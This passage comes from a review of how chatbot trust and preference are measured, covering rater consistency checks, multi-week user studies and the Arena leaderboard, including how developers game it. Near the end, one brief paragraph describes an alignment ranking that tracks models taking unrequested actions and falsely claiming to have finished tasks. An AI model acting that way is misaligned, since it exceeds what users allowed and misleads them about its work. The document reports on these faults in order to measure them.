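They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone who clicks at random but not to rank careful raters. If a developer requires matching answers on 14 of 20 repeated choices, a random clicker has about a 6% chance of passing, and a rater whose choices normally match 80% of the time has about a 9% chance of failing. Repeats spread over a working day could also help test Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis about strain, because they would show whether a rater chooses comforting replies more often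 as the day goes on.

**Reworded items** show whether answers depend on the phrasing. If different raters see different versions, the check needs no extra ratings, but it is difficult to write versions that mean the same thing. For example, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend pairing a question about how harmful a prompt is with one about how dangerous it is, yet an insulting joke could be harmful without being dangerous. They estimate that writing 1,000 such pairs might take two to four hours of skilled work, or 7 to 14 seconds per pair, which is surely too optimistic.

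**Random order** protects against a preference for one side of the screen. In a classic experiment that Wu describes, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason. Software can randomize which reply appears on the left at almost no cost, so that the bias cancels out on average. To find out which raters have the bias, a developer has to show them some pairs of replies twice, with the positions swapped, and pay for the extra ratings.

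A more thorough check would have the same people rate 20–30% of the items again after a week or two, test reworded versions on each person, and interview some of them about how they decided. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that this would raise the cost of collecting the ratings by at least 50%, and possibly double it. They recommend it mainly for datasets that many developers will use.

The interviews matter because the other checks can't detect a consistent misunderstanding. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every consistency test while answering different questions. A developer who finds inconsistent answers should therefore check the questions before removing any raters. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving their answers less weight, produces a better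 reward model.

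## Studies that follow the same users over weeks or months

A novelty effect is a change over time, so researchers can't detect one in a single session. They have to measure the same people's use or opinions repeatedly. Even then, enthusiasm may fall for reasons other than novelty wearing off, because other things also change while a study runs.

### Telling novelty from other changes

| Why ratings or use might change | What researchers would expect to see | How they can check |
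|---|---|---|
| Novelty wears off | On the same date, newcomers are keener than experienced users | Start people at different times |
| Users learn how the system works | Experienced users do better at the same task | Give both groups a skill test |
| The study is tiring | People doing an unrelated daily task lose interest too | Add an active control group |
| Unhappy users drop out | People who left gave lower early ratings than people who stayed | Compare their early ratings |
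| The developer updates the model, or the season changes | Everyone's ratings shift in the same week | Start people at different times, or keep the model fixed |

Suppose researchers randomly choose half of their participants to start using a chatbot in January and the other half to start in March. The January group rates it 4.4 out of 5 at first and 3.9 in March. If the March group rates it 4.4 in its first week, the whole fall is due to experience. If that rating is 3.9, none of the fall is due to experience, and an update or the time of year is a more likely cause. If it is 4.1, then 0.3 points of the fall come from changes that affected everyone and 0.2 from experience.

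Differences between experienced and new users can still reflect novelty, learning and fatigue. The group that starts in March can answer the same survey questions from January onward about the tools it already uses, so that both groups are equally tired of surveys. Skill tests help identify the effect of learning. Someone who sends fewer messages may have lost interest or may now get what they want on the first try. Researchers can find out which by giving newcomers and experienced users the same task.

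Learning to use a system can also lower or raise trust in it. In *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026) surveyed 27 users of My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, over four weeks. Users' trust changed as they adjusted their expectations, improved their prompts and decided when to rely on the chatbot.

An active control group does something else that takes similar time and effort, with the same surveys and pay. Researchers then subtract:

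effect of the chatbot = change in the chatbot group − change in the control group

Fatigue and the season affect both the chatbot group and the control group, so their effects mostly cancel out when the groups are compared. If the control task is also new to people, part of the chatbot's novelty effect cancels out too.

People who are paid to use a chatbot every day tend to do so whether or not they like it, so the simplest way to check whether they accept it is to see who keeps using it after payment ends. Only one of the trials below did this, and none staggered participants' start dates.

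### Trials in which interest fell

In the best-known earlier study, Croes and Antheunis (2021) asked 118 people to get to know Mitsuku, a social chatbot built from hand-written rules, in seven five-minute chats over three weeks. According to a summary in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), people felt less social attraction to Mitsuku over time, told it less about themselves, and did not see it as a friend at the end. The study had no control group, so these declines may have happened because people tired of the schedule or learned how limited Mitsuku was.

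Newer chatbots can also lose people's interest. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) reports a seven-week trial that randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of a chatbot that commented on their food diaries. One used fixed message templates, another used a language model to reword the templates, and the third added counselling from a language model. Of the 87 people who started, 81 finished.

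| Version | Messages per week, week 1 → week 7 | Days of use per week | Messages per day of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 23.2 → 9.8 | 5.3 → 4.4 | 4.4 → 2.2 |
| Reworded | 24.3 → 10.2 | 5.3 → 4.7 | 4.6 → 2.2 |
| Reworded, with counselling | 27.8 → 13.4 | 4.9 → 5.1 | 5.6 → 2.6 |

The researchers asked people to use the chatbot at least five times a week, gave them weekly vouchers and sent reminders. People kept using it on about five days a week, but the amount they wrote each time fell by about half. A researcher who counted only days of use would have missed most of the decline.

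Fading novelty is a plausible cause, but the trial can't separate it from other possible causes. Between 32% and 59% of each group said the chatbot had trouble understanding them, for example when they made typos, and people who learned which phrases worked would have needed fewer attempts. Keeping a food diary is also tiring. In addition, the chatbot temporarily lost access to the diaries, and the researchers had to retrain the counselling model.

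The trial also shows that a quick preference test can be a poor guide to later use. In a separate test, 20 online workers compared template messages with reworded ones. They preferred the reworded version about 65% of the time and found it more natural 72% of the time. In the seven-week trial, though, rewording made no clear difference to how much people used the chatbot. With about 27 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only large differences, of around 0.8 standard deviations, so rewording may still have increased use a little.

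### What happened when the payments stopped

Guingrich and Graziano recruited 183 people through Prolific and randomly assigned them to one of two daily tasks. One group chatted with Replika, a companion app, and the other played word games such as Wordle. Everyone had to spend at least ten minutes a day on the task for 21 days, send screenshots as proof and complete four surveys. They earned a bonus for each week in which they did the task on at least five days.

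While participants were being paid, their use hardly changed, from an average of 6.7 days in the first week to 6.5 in the third. Four weeks after the trial ended, 65 people from each group answered another survey. Only 22% of the Replika group had continued using the app at all after the trial, while 62% of the word-game group had continued playing. About 9% of the Replika group and 40% of the word-game group said they were still doing so.

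Missing answers are unlikely to explain the gap. Even if everyone missing from the Replika group had continued and everyone missing from the word-game group had stopped, including those who dropped out during the trial, the two rates would only be equal, at about 43%.

But the gap is not a pure measure of novelty, because many people played Wordle before the trial and some participants may have gone back to an existing habit. Unlike most Replika users, the people assigned to the app had also not sought out a companion. The result is good evidence that three weeks of paid daily use did not create a lasting habit in most people assigned to the chatbot, but weaker evidence about people who choose one for themselves.

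On days 7 and 14 of the trial, the Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support than the word-game group. By day 21, there was no significant difference. If the trial had ended after two weeks, the researchers would have reported the effect and missed this change.

In the Replika group, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a bigger effect on their social lives (a correlation of 0.52). In the control group, people who saw the word games as more humanlike also reported a bigger effect (0.33), so some of the association probably reflects how people answer questionnaires rather than what the chatbot did to them.

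### The same exercises with a robot

In *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, Kian, Zong and colleagues (2025) gave 26 students daily exercises based on cognitive behavioral therapy, a common talking therapy. Twelve students used a text chatbot, and 14 had a small crocheted robot in their homes that spoke the replies. The same language model led the exercises in both groups.

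With the chatbot, the share of students' replies that showed active engagement fell from 79% on the first day to 69% on the last. With the robot, it rose from 84% to 90%. The share that revealed personal opinions or feelings fell from 20% to 12% with the chatbot and rose from 27% to 42% with the robot.

Both groups did the same exercises, so boredom with them can't by itself explain why the groups moved in opposite directions. But the groups were tiny, and the comparison used only the first and last days. The exercises also became optional after day 8. A talking robot may stay novel for longer than a chatbot, in which case its advantage could disappear after two weeks.

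### Second thoughts about an answer

People can also change their minds about a particular answer. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, gave eight people a browser extension that asked them to rate conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. If a participant later received an email on a similar subject, the extension asked them to reconsider the rating. Over two weeks, it captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart.

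Participants lowered their trust rating 32 times, raised it 8 times and left it unchanged 31 times. The average change was −0.38 on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). One participant asked ChatGPT about a workplace policy, confidently told colleagues about it, and then learned from a colleague that the employer had repealed it. Others tried a recipe or compared travel suggestions with other websites.

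The changes in ratings look more like learning than fading novelty. All eight people had already used language models for at least a year, and they often changed a rating because they had learned something new about the answer. An immediate rating may therefore be too high even when the user is very familiar with the system.

The evidence is still limited. Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested five qualities, and only trust changed significantly. Five independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance 23% of the time. The 71 pairs of ratings also came from only eight people. All 29 changes to the clarity ratings were downward, yet the p-value was 0.068. Treating each change as independent would have given a far smaller p-value, so the test apparently compared people, and only a few of them may have changed their ratings.

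The method may also have encouraged people to change their ratings. The extension showed them the old answer and asked whether they would now rate it differently, which hints that they should. One participant said that the repeated surveys had made them more critical of the chatbot's habit of agreeing with them. A group that rated the same answers again after two days, without the reminder about related events, would help separate the effect of being asked from the effect of experience.

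### Ten months of falling willingness to delegate

The longest evidence of decline comes from a six-wave US survey. According to a summary from the podcast network WRKdefined, the survey collected data from more than 1,000 participants over ten months. Participants became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. The decline was largest for personal tasks, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly steady. The summary gives no figures for the size of the decline.

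The survey is probably the one reported in Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation*, a conference abstract from a German research institute. The abstract describes six waves about two months apart, from late 2024 to mid-2025, in which people answered questions about their favourite AI based on a language model. The number of participants fell from 1,007 in the first wave to 434 in the last.

That is a loss of 57%, although the researchers tried to keep participants. IWM Tübingen's *AI Trends Wave6 Survey*, apparently the questionnaire for the final wave, promised higher pay for each successive survey and an extra $10 for completing all six. The panel excluded people who neither used AI nor were willing to start.

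Comparing the answers of the 434 who stayed with their own earlier answers would prevent departures from shifting the average, but it would not show how the 573 who left had changed. If willingness fell by an average of 0.3 points among those who stayed, an average rise of 0.23 points among those who left would keep the overall average the same. But people who lost interest in AI may have been more likely to leave, in which case the decline across the whole group would be larger than among those who stayed.

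The decline could also have causes other than fading novelty. Many participants were probably not new to AI, and both the products and the news about them changed over the ten months. Recruiting some new people at each wave would help, for the same reason as a staggered start. If new recruits in mid-2025 were as unwilling to delegate as the original group had become, repeated surveys would not be the cause.

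WRKdefined interprets the pattern as calibration, meaning that people learned to match their trust to what AI can do. This is plausible because the fall in willingness depended on the type of task, but people could also have become too cautious. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know how well the AI did the tasks that people stopped giving it.

### Studies in which opinions improved

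Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found the opposite pattern over five consecutive days. They paid people to discuss relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version had access to earlier conversations, another to the person's answers to a long survey, and a third to no personal information. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the researchers analysed 992 of them.

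In every group, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful as the days passed. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points per session, or 0.6 points between the first and last. Ratings of competence and usefulness each rose by 0.14 points per session. Personalisation made no clear difference to any of these trends.

A general drift toward higher scores would not fully explain these results, because ratings of the replies' appropriateness stayed flat. Dropout was under 10% and similar in the three groups, so it is unlikely to explain the whole rise either. But there was no comparison group that went without a chatbot or started later, so the rise could come from learning, growing comfort with the researchers' questions or the daily change of topic. It could also easily reverse in the second week.

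A single session would also have given a misleading picture of personalisation. On the first day, people who used the version with survey information were 0.39 points less inclined to follow its advice than people who used the ordinary chatbot. The gap then shrank by about 0.05 points per session, which would halve it by day five, a pattern that resembles a primacy effect.

Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) followed 149 people for five weeks in *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*. They asked 89 of them to use one of four chatbots for social or emotional conversations for at least ten minutes a day, while the other 60 used AI as they normally would. In the first group, participants' attachment to the AI rose by an estimated 33 percentage points, and how empathetic they perceived it to be rose by 26 points.

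The comparison group helps to rule out seasonal changes, but its members rated AI in general, while people with an assigned chatbot rated that chatbot. The suggested activities included building a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot, so a demand effect could explain some of the rise in attachment.

A rise in users' comfort with delegating may also depend on the AI having one clear job. In *DoubleAgents* (2025), organisers used an AI system to help coordinate people and schedules. Their comfort with delegating planning rose from about 5 to 6.5 out of 7 over a deployment, and they said the system had become more predictable. This fits the ten-month survey, in which willingness to delegate professional writing held up better than willingness to delegate personal tasks.

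### Dependence can rise while enthusiasm falls

The direction of change also depends on what researchers ask. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. Their average self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, while their positive and negative attitudes to AI both weakened and they reported less motivation to use it. A questionnaire only about attitudes would have suggested that AI was becoming less important to them.

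The average dependence score rose, but only 41% of people had a higher score at the end than at the start.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), people's confidence in AI's reliability rose over three waves, but their confidence in its handling of data fell from 5.9 to 4.9. The share who called using AI for an academic thesis "cheating" fell from 67% to 39%, then rose to 70%. The first two waves alone would have suggested a rapid change in norms. The published percentages are all consistent with groups of 21, 18 and 23 people, and chance could plausibly produce such a swing in groups that small.

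### The largest trial: a month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 28-day trial of 981 people, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a way of chatting (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

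Assignment to a group had no significant effect on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. With about 330 people per type of chatbot, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, so it probably didn't miss a large effect.

An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, reported small benefits of voice over text. That analysis compared people who had used the chatbot for the same amount of time, which weakened the random assignment. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and expressive-voice users averaged 6.2, so someone who chats for six minutes a day is unusually keen for a text user but typical for an expressive-voice user. Comparing the two mixes up the effect of the voice with differences in how keen the users were.

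People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less, and reported more dependence and problematic use. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and the topic but let people decide how long to talk, so this does not show that the extra use harmed them. Average daily use ranged from 1 minute to almost 28.

Suppose the chatbot had no effect on loneliness, but 100 participants went through a break-up in the second week, which made them 0.5 points lonelier and led them to chat for 15 minutes a day instead of 5. At the end, the heavy users would be 0.5 points lonelier than everyone else. Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' initial loneliness, but that would not remove this difference, because the break-ups happened later.

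Lonely people could also chat more and become lonelier as a result. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to 5 or 30 minutes of chatting a day. The existing groups provide only a weak test. Voice users spent up to two minutes a day longer than text users and did not have significantly worse outcomes, but two minutes may be too little to matter.

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the changes over the month are hard to interpret. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly on average, which Fang and colleagues note could reflect holidays or the season. They first measured dependence after a week of use, so the baseline already included any change during that week, when novelty is probably strongest.

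### A second paper on the same people

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports on the same 28-day trial of 981 people as Fang and colleagues' paper. The sample, the nine groups and the average age match, and Shi, Fang and colleagues refer readers to the other paper for the remaining outcomes. The two papers are therefore one set of evidence about a month of use.

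The new result is that the share of people willing to choose AI to talk to about personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share willing to choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. (People could pick both.) Willingness to choose AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned to personal topics and 9.5 points among those who chose their own topics. It fell by 1.2 points among those assigned to impersonal topics.

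This comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than the one between light and heavy users, because the researchers randomly assigned the topics. The main threat is attrition, because only 1,394 of the 2,539 people enrolled completed the four weeks. Missing surveys, skipped daily tasks and other exclusions reduced the sample to 981, or 39% of those enrolled.

Attrition may have made the groups less comparable. Before the trial, 31.6% of the people in the personal-topics group would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% in the impersonal-topics group. If the groups were about the same size, random assignment would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand times. Perhaps people who disliked the idea of confiding in AI were more likely to quit when they had to do it every day. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial choices, which helps, but those who remained may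 also have been more open to changing their minds.

The same paper includes two single-session experiments, in which people discussed an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or another participant. Right afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that these immediate preferences may not last. The month-long trial is some evidence that preferences can stay changed while people keep using the chatbot, but the researchers did not measure them again after the daily conversations stopped.

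### Comparing the studies

| Study | Length | People analysed | Comparison | Attrition | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croes and Antheunis, Mitsuku | 3 weeks | 118 | None | – | Attraction and disclosure fell |
| Li and colleagues, nutrition | 7 weeks | 81 | Simpler chatbot | 7% | Messages fell by more than half |
| Guingrich and Graziano, Replika | 3 weeks, then 4 unpaid | 155, then 130 | Word games | 15%, then 16% | 22% continued, against 62% for games |
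| Kian and colleagues, therapy exercises | 2 weeks | 26 | Robot | 7% | Engagement fell with chatbot, rose with robot |
| Gebreegziabher and colleagues, second ratings | 2 weeks | 8 | None | 61% of conversations had no second rating | Trust in answers fell |
| Ehrhardt, six-wave survey | 10 months | 434 in last wave | None | 57% | Willingness to delegate fell |
| Akbulut and colleagues, relationship advice | 5 days | 992 | Chatbot without personal information | 10% | Competence, usefulness and closeness rose |
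| Chandra and colleagues, emotional use | 5 weeks | 149 | Usual use of AI | 25% | Attachment and perceived empathy rose |
| Fang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, ChatGPT | 4 weeks | 981 | Other versions and topics | 61%, including exclusions | Preference for AI rose |

The results conflict less than the last column suggests. Several of the declines are in what people did, such as writing messages or continuing without pay, while most of the increases are in what people said about a chatbot they were paid to use. Someone can feel closer to a chatbot after five days of conversation and still stop using it when the study ends. The declines in trust and willingness to delegate don't fit this pattern, but they came from people using AI in their ordinary lives, where a wrong answer can have consequences.

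Payment is probably one reason that five weeks of emotional conversations lost more people than seven weeks of food diaries. Chandra and colleagues paid the recommended hourly rate for each part, whether or not people finished, because they considered this fairer than holding money back. They acknowledge that it probably increased dropout. Large bonuses for finishing keep more people in a study, including those who would otherwise have quit because they disliked the chatbot. Researchers then get a more complete set of ratings but lose a useful sign of whether people accept the system.

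The percentages are also hard to compare because researchers start counting at different points. Akbulut and colleagues calculated their dropout rate from the people who completed the first session. If they had started from the 1,381 people who completed the initial survey, the rate would have been 28%, though that counts as dropouts 82 people whom the researchers excluded for careless answers.

### How long does a study need to be?

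No study length guarantees that a result will last. A reasonable minimum for calling trust or acceptance "lasting" is about three months, with at least three evenly spaced measurements and a final month in which nobody is paid to use the system, though no study has tested this rule of thumb directly. Shorter studies have missed changes that mattered, since one effect of Replika was present at two weeks and gone at three, and use of the nutrition chatbot fell substantially over seven weeks.

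A study needs at least three measurements because two can't show whether a change is slowing down. Suppose ratings fall by 0.4 points in the first six weeks and 0.2 in the next six. If each fall continues to be half the one before, as with the fading novelty bonus described earlier, ratings will drop by another 0.2 in total after the study ends. If ratings instead fall by 0.4 in both periods, they show no sign of levelling off, and the researchers need to keep measuring.

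Even then, the conclusion should state the period. A study can support "people still used it three months after payment ended", but not "people accept it", which has no time limit. A claim about acceptance needs evidence of continued voluntary use, which usage logs can show more easily than surveys. A claim about trust needs repeated questions about trust, and the year-long rise in dependence alongside weaker attitudes shows why use can't measure trust.

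By this standard, none of the trials in the table establishes lasting trust or acceptance. The ten-month survey is long enough, but it lost more than half its participants and covered people's favourite AI rather than one system. The Replika trial comes closest to a proper test of continued use, and most of its participants stopped using Replika.

Longer studies have their own drawback, because developers replace their models every few months. Researchers can keep an old version running so that everyone uses the same system, but by the end they may be measuring trust in a chatbot that few people still use. If they let participants move to each new version, they can learn whether people stay with the product, but they need to stagger participants' start dates to tell whether changes in opinion come from the users or from the updates.

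## Records from deployed chatbots and public leaderboards

In most of the trials above, people used a chatbot because researchers had asked or paid them to. Companies and public websites keep records of people who came on their own, asked whatever they liked and left when they wanted. These records cover far more people than any trial, and many of the tasks are real. But they contain little about who the people were or why they stopped coming, and on public leaderboards, developers have ways to improve their own results.

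### How Arena collects votes

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, in April 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The site picks two unnamed models to answer a visitor's question. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for a winner, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, and software filters out conversations that mention a model or company by name.

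By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes. Arena converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, on a scale where a lead of d points wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time and a 10-point lead 51%.

Visitors write their own questions, so developers can't rely on training a model to memorise a fixed list of answers. Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' votes agreed well with expert ratings.

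### Who votes, and what they ask

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that Arena's data depend on people's decisions to use the site and to vote. The site had received more than a million visitors by March 2024, and most of them probably never voted, though some came only to chat with a model they had chosen. Voting jumped when Arena added new models or updated the leaderboard, which suggests that many voters follow AI news.

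The public vote log identifies voters only by a scrambled version of their network address, so outsiders can't reweight the votes by age, politics or occupation the way HUMAINE's researchers could with their recruited groups.

The questions people ask are some evidence of who votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) write in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's users skew toward software developers. One released set of 33,000 conversations has dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The mix also changes over time, with the share of questions in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

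People may also behave differently on a site built for comparing chatbots. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes one such site run by the French government, warns that visitors may type short questions to test the models instead of trying to get something done. Conversations on Arena averaged only 1.3 turns in the early data, so most votes were based on a first answer. A model that handles short test questions well but loses track of long projects could therefore do better on these sites than in everyday work.

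Arena's effective sample is large even though a few people vote a lot. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes and found that the most active 1% of voters had cast 22% of them, or about 70 each. If the within-rater correlation is 0.05, as in earlier examples, and voters within each group (the top 1% and the rest) cast equal numbers of votes, the 1.26 million votes are equivalent to about 700,000 independent ones. With the same correlation, Anthropic's early data, most of which came from about 20 people, were equivalent to at most 625. However, Arena's voters may not resemble the people who will use the models.

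### The same models, judged more harshly

Chen and colleagues tested whether voters' standards change by comparing votes on the same pair of models at different times. They used only votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions had stayed fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in each of 14 pairs that people had judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

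The order of the models was much more stable. In 2024, people rejected both answers more often, but when they picked a winner, the share who chose the stronger model showed no trend. That share is an average, so it could have stayed flat even if it rose for some pairs of models and fell for others.

Changes in who votes don't explain the whole rise, because it also appears when the same people's votes are compared over time. Among people who voted over at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month.

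Arena also has a natural version of a staggered start, since new people arrive all the time. Newcomers in 2024 were harsher than newcomers in 2023 from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. The site losing its novelty would not explain this difference, because both groups were new to it. Chen and colleagues attribute it to better models raising everyone's standards. But many newcomers had presumably used other chatbots already, so fading excitement about chatbots in general could produce the same pattern.

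Harder questions are another possible cause. Controlling for language, subject, difficulty and conversation length only reduced the rise to 1.57 points a month, and it was still 1.30 for easy questions in English. However, the log doesn't contain the questions, and these controls explained only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair, so the questions may have become harder in ways the labels don't capture.

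Drift in users' standards can hide progress. An average model on Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against an average model from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 20.6%, compared with 19.4% at the start. A developer who trained on "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from both years would be mixing two standards.

One remedy is to keep some old models in circulation as a reference. Chen and colleagues used votes on other models to estimate how much harsher people had become each month. When they subtracted this estimate from each model's own results, the average rise fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

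### Testing many versions and publishing one

Self-selection among voters and gaming by developers affect the rankings independently, so fixing one problem would not remove the other.

Singh and colleagues examined records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that Arena let developers test unreleased versions under code names, then publish a score only for the version they released. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from universities.

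Testing many versions raises the best score because the versions differ in quality and because chance inflates some scores. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance typically shifts a score by about 6 points. The highest scorer among 50 equally good versions would therefore score about 14 points too high. In its reply to the paper, Arena estimated the effect of chance at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink toward zero as new people voted on the released model.

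Singh and colleagues' simulation suggested much bigger gains, though the paper inconsistently reports about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena correctly objected that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. The best of 27 versions will score about two standard deviations above their average, which is 20 points if the standard deviation is 10 and 100 points if it is 50.

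The researchers also tried it on the real site. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and the two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was due to chance. Both sides can be right, because a developer with many attempts can exploit chance differences in scores. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

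The disagreement is about the part of the gain that isn't luck. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But a developer with 27 attempts can find the version that Arena's voters like most, which may not be the best version for anyone else, while a rival with one attempt has to guess. This objection is stronger than the one about luck, because more votes would not remove the advantage.

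Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest case of a leaderboard entry differing from the model released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that its entry was a version customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version. Until then, anyone who chose Llama 4 for its ranking would have been using a different model from the one voters had liked.

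Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed by Arena's first response to the paper because it did not address companies' incentive to submit dozens of versions and hide the weaker scores. When scores are hidden, outsiders also lose evidence about how reliably a company builds good models.

### Unequal shares of the votes

Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others'. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons in a day, while the highest daily figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

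Showing one model more often makes its score more precise but doesn't by itself raise it, because Arena reweights the votes. The developer also gets more of the visitors' questions to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them.

The paper reported that open-source models received less than 9% of the data. Arena disputed this figure and put the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of the difference arises because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately from those that only have downloadable weights. Together, the two kinds received 38.6%.

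Singh and colleagues tested how useful the data are by training three copies of a small model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. On a set of 500 hard questions from the site, the copies beat a reference model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On a general knowledge test, the two copies trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the one trained without it. Another language model judged the answers to the 500 questions, so Arena is right that the experiment doesn't measure how human votes would change. It is still decent evidence that developers can train for this kind of question without making a model better overall. Developers also benefit from repetition, since 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

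The researchers also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. If users ask more coding questions after a model is removed, its score will still reflect the older mix of questions. Removing old models also leaves fewer fixed references for measuring changes in voters' standards.

Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena depends on the large developers' cooperation.

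### Arena today

Arena has adopted some of the critics' suggestions. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it promises a public list of retired models and marks scores from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Developers who publish a score early must confirm in writing that they tested the same model they will release, which addresses the Llama 4 problem.

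Developers can still test several versions privately and withdraw them, and Arena shares the results only with the developer. Arena has not adopted Singh and colleagues' first recommendation, which was to publish every score. The minimum number of votes has also fallen. LMArena's older *Leaderboard Policy* set the usual target at 3,000 votes, or fewer if the score was already precise enough. The current minimum is 1,000, though Arena says it usually collects more. With 1,000 votes, chance typically shifts a score by about 11 points.

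Under Arena's current policy, public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments for the leaderboard's integrity and visitors' experience. The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, gave the example of showing new and leading models more often. The current version omits this example but does not rule out the practice.

Arena is now a large business whose customers include the companies it ranks. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue in June. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report. Selling to companies it ranks makes Arena's hidden private scores harder to defend, although it doesn't mean that Arena favours its customers.

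The same report describes a new alignment ranking that covers whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely say that they have finished a task. The ranking is a useful addition because a visitor comparing two pleasant answers may not notice these faults.

### How people's use of Copilot changed

Logs of ordinary chatbot use contain no votes, but they can show how habits develop. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied 11,905 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so most were probably new users. A language model assigned each conversation one of nine purposes, such as looking up a fact, and one of 30 subjects.

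Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into four equal parts. The number of distinct purposes and subjects fell by roughly 10–30% from the first part to the last. This fits a novelty effect, in which people try many things at first and then settle on a few. They may have settled on what Copilot was good for, so the narrower range doesn't mean they liked it less. People who had fewer conversations on their later days would also have had fewer chances to try something different.

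In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, less active users instead explored more over time, while the most active showed no clear change. WildChat's organisers offered free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers, in return for permission to share the conversations. Even its least active users asked about programming in 14.5% of conversations, compared with 5.1% for the least active Copilot users.

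The contrast may partly come from how the datasets identify people. WildChat uses scrambled network addresses, so two colleagues on the same office network could look like one person who had developed a new interest. Copilot's records use account logins and cookies, which are more reliable. Developers have used WildChat to train and test models, so its unusual users matter beyond this comparison.

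The Copilot logs also show how a trend across all users can mislead. Over six months, the share of conversations in which users looked up a simple fact fell from 62.4% to 49.2%, and the share in which they asked for a piece of writing rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Most of the shift came from newcomers who used Copilot differently from the start. Individuals changed very little, so the trend doesn't show that people were learning to use Copilot for harder tasks.

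### People who leave

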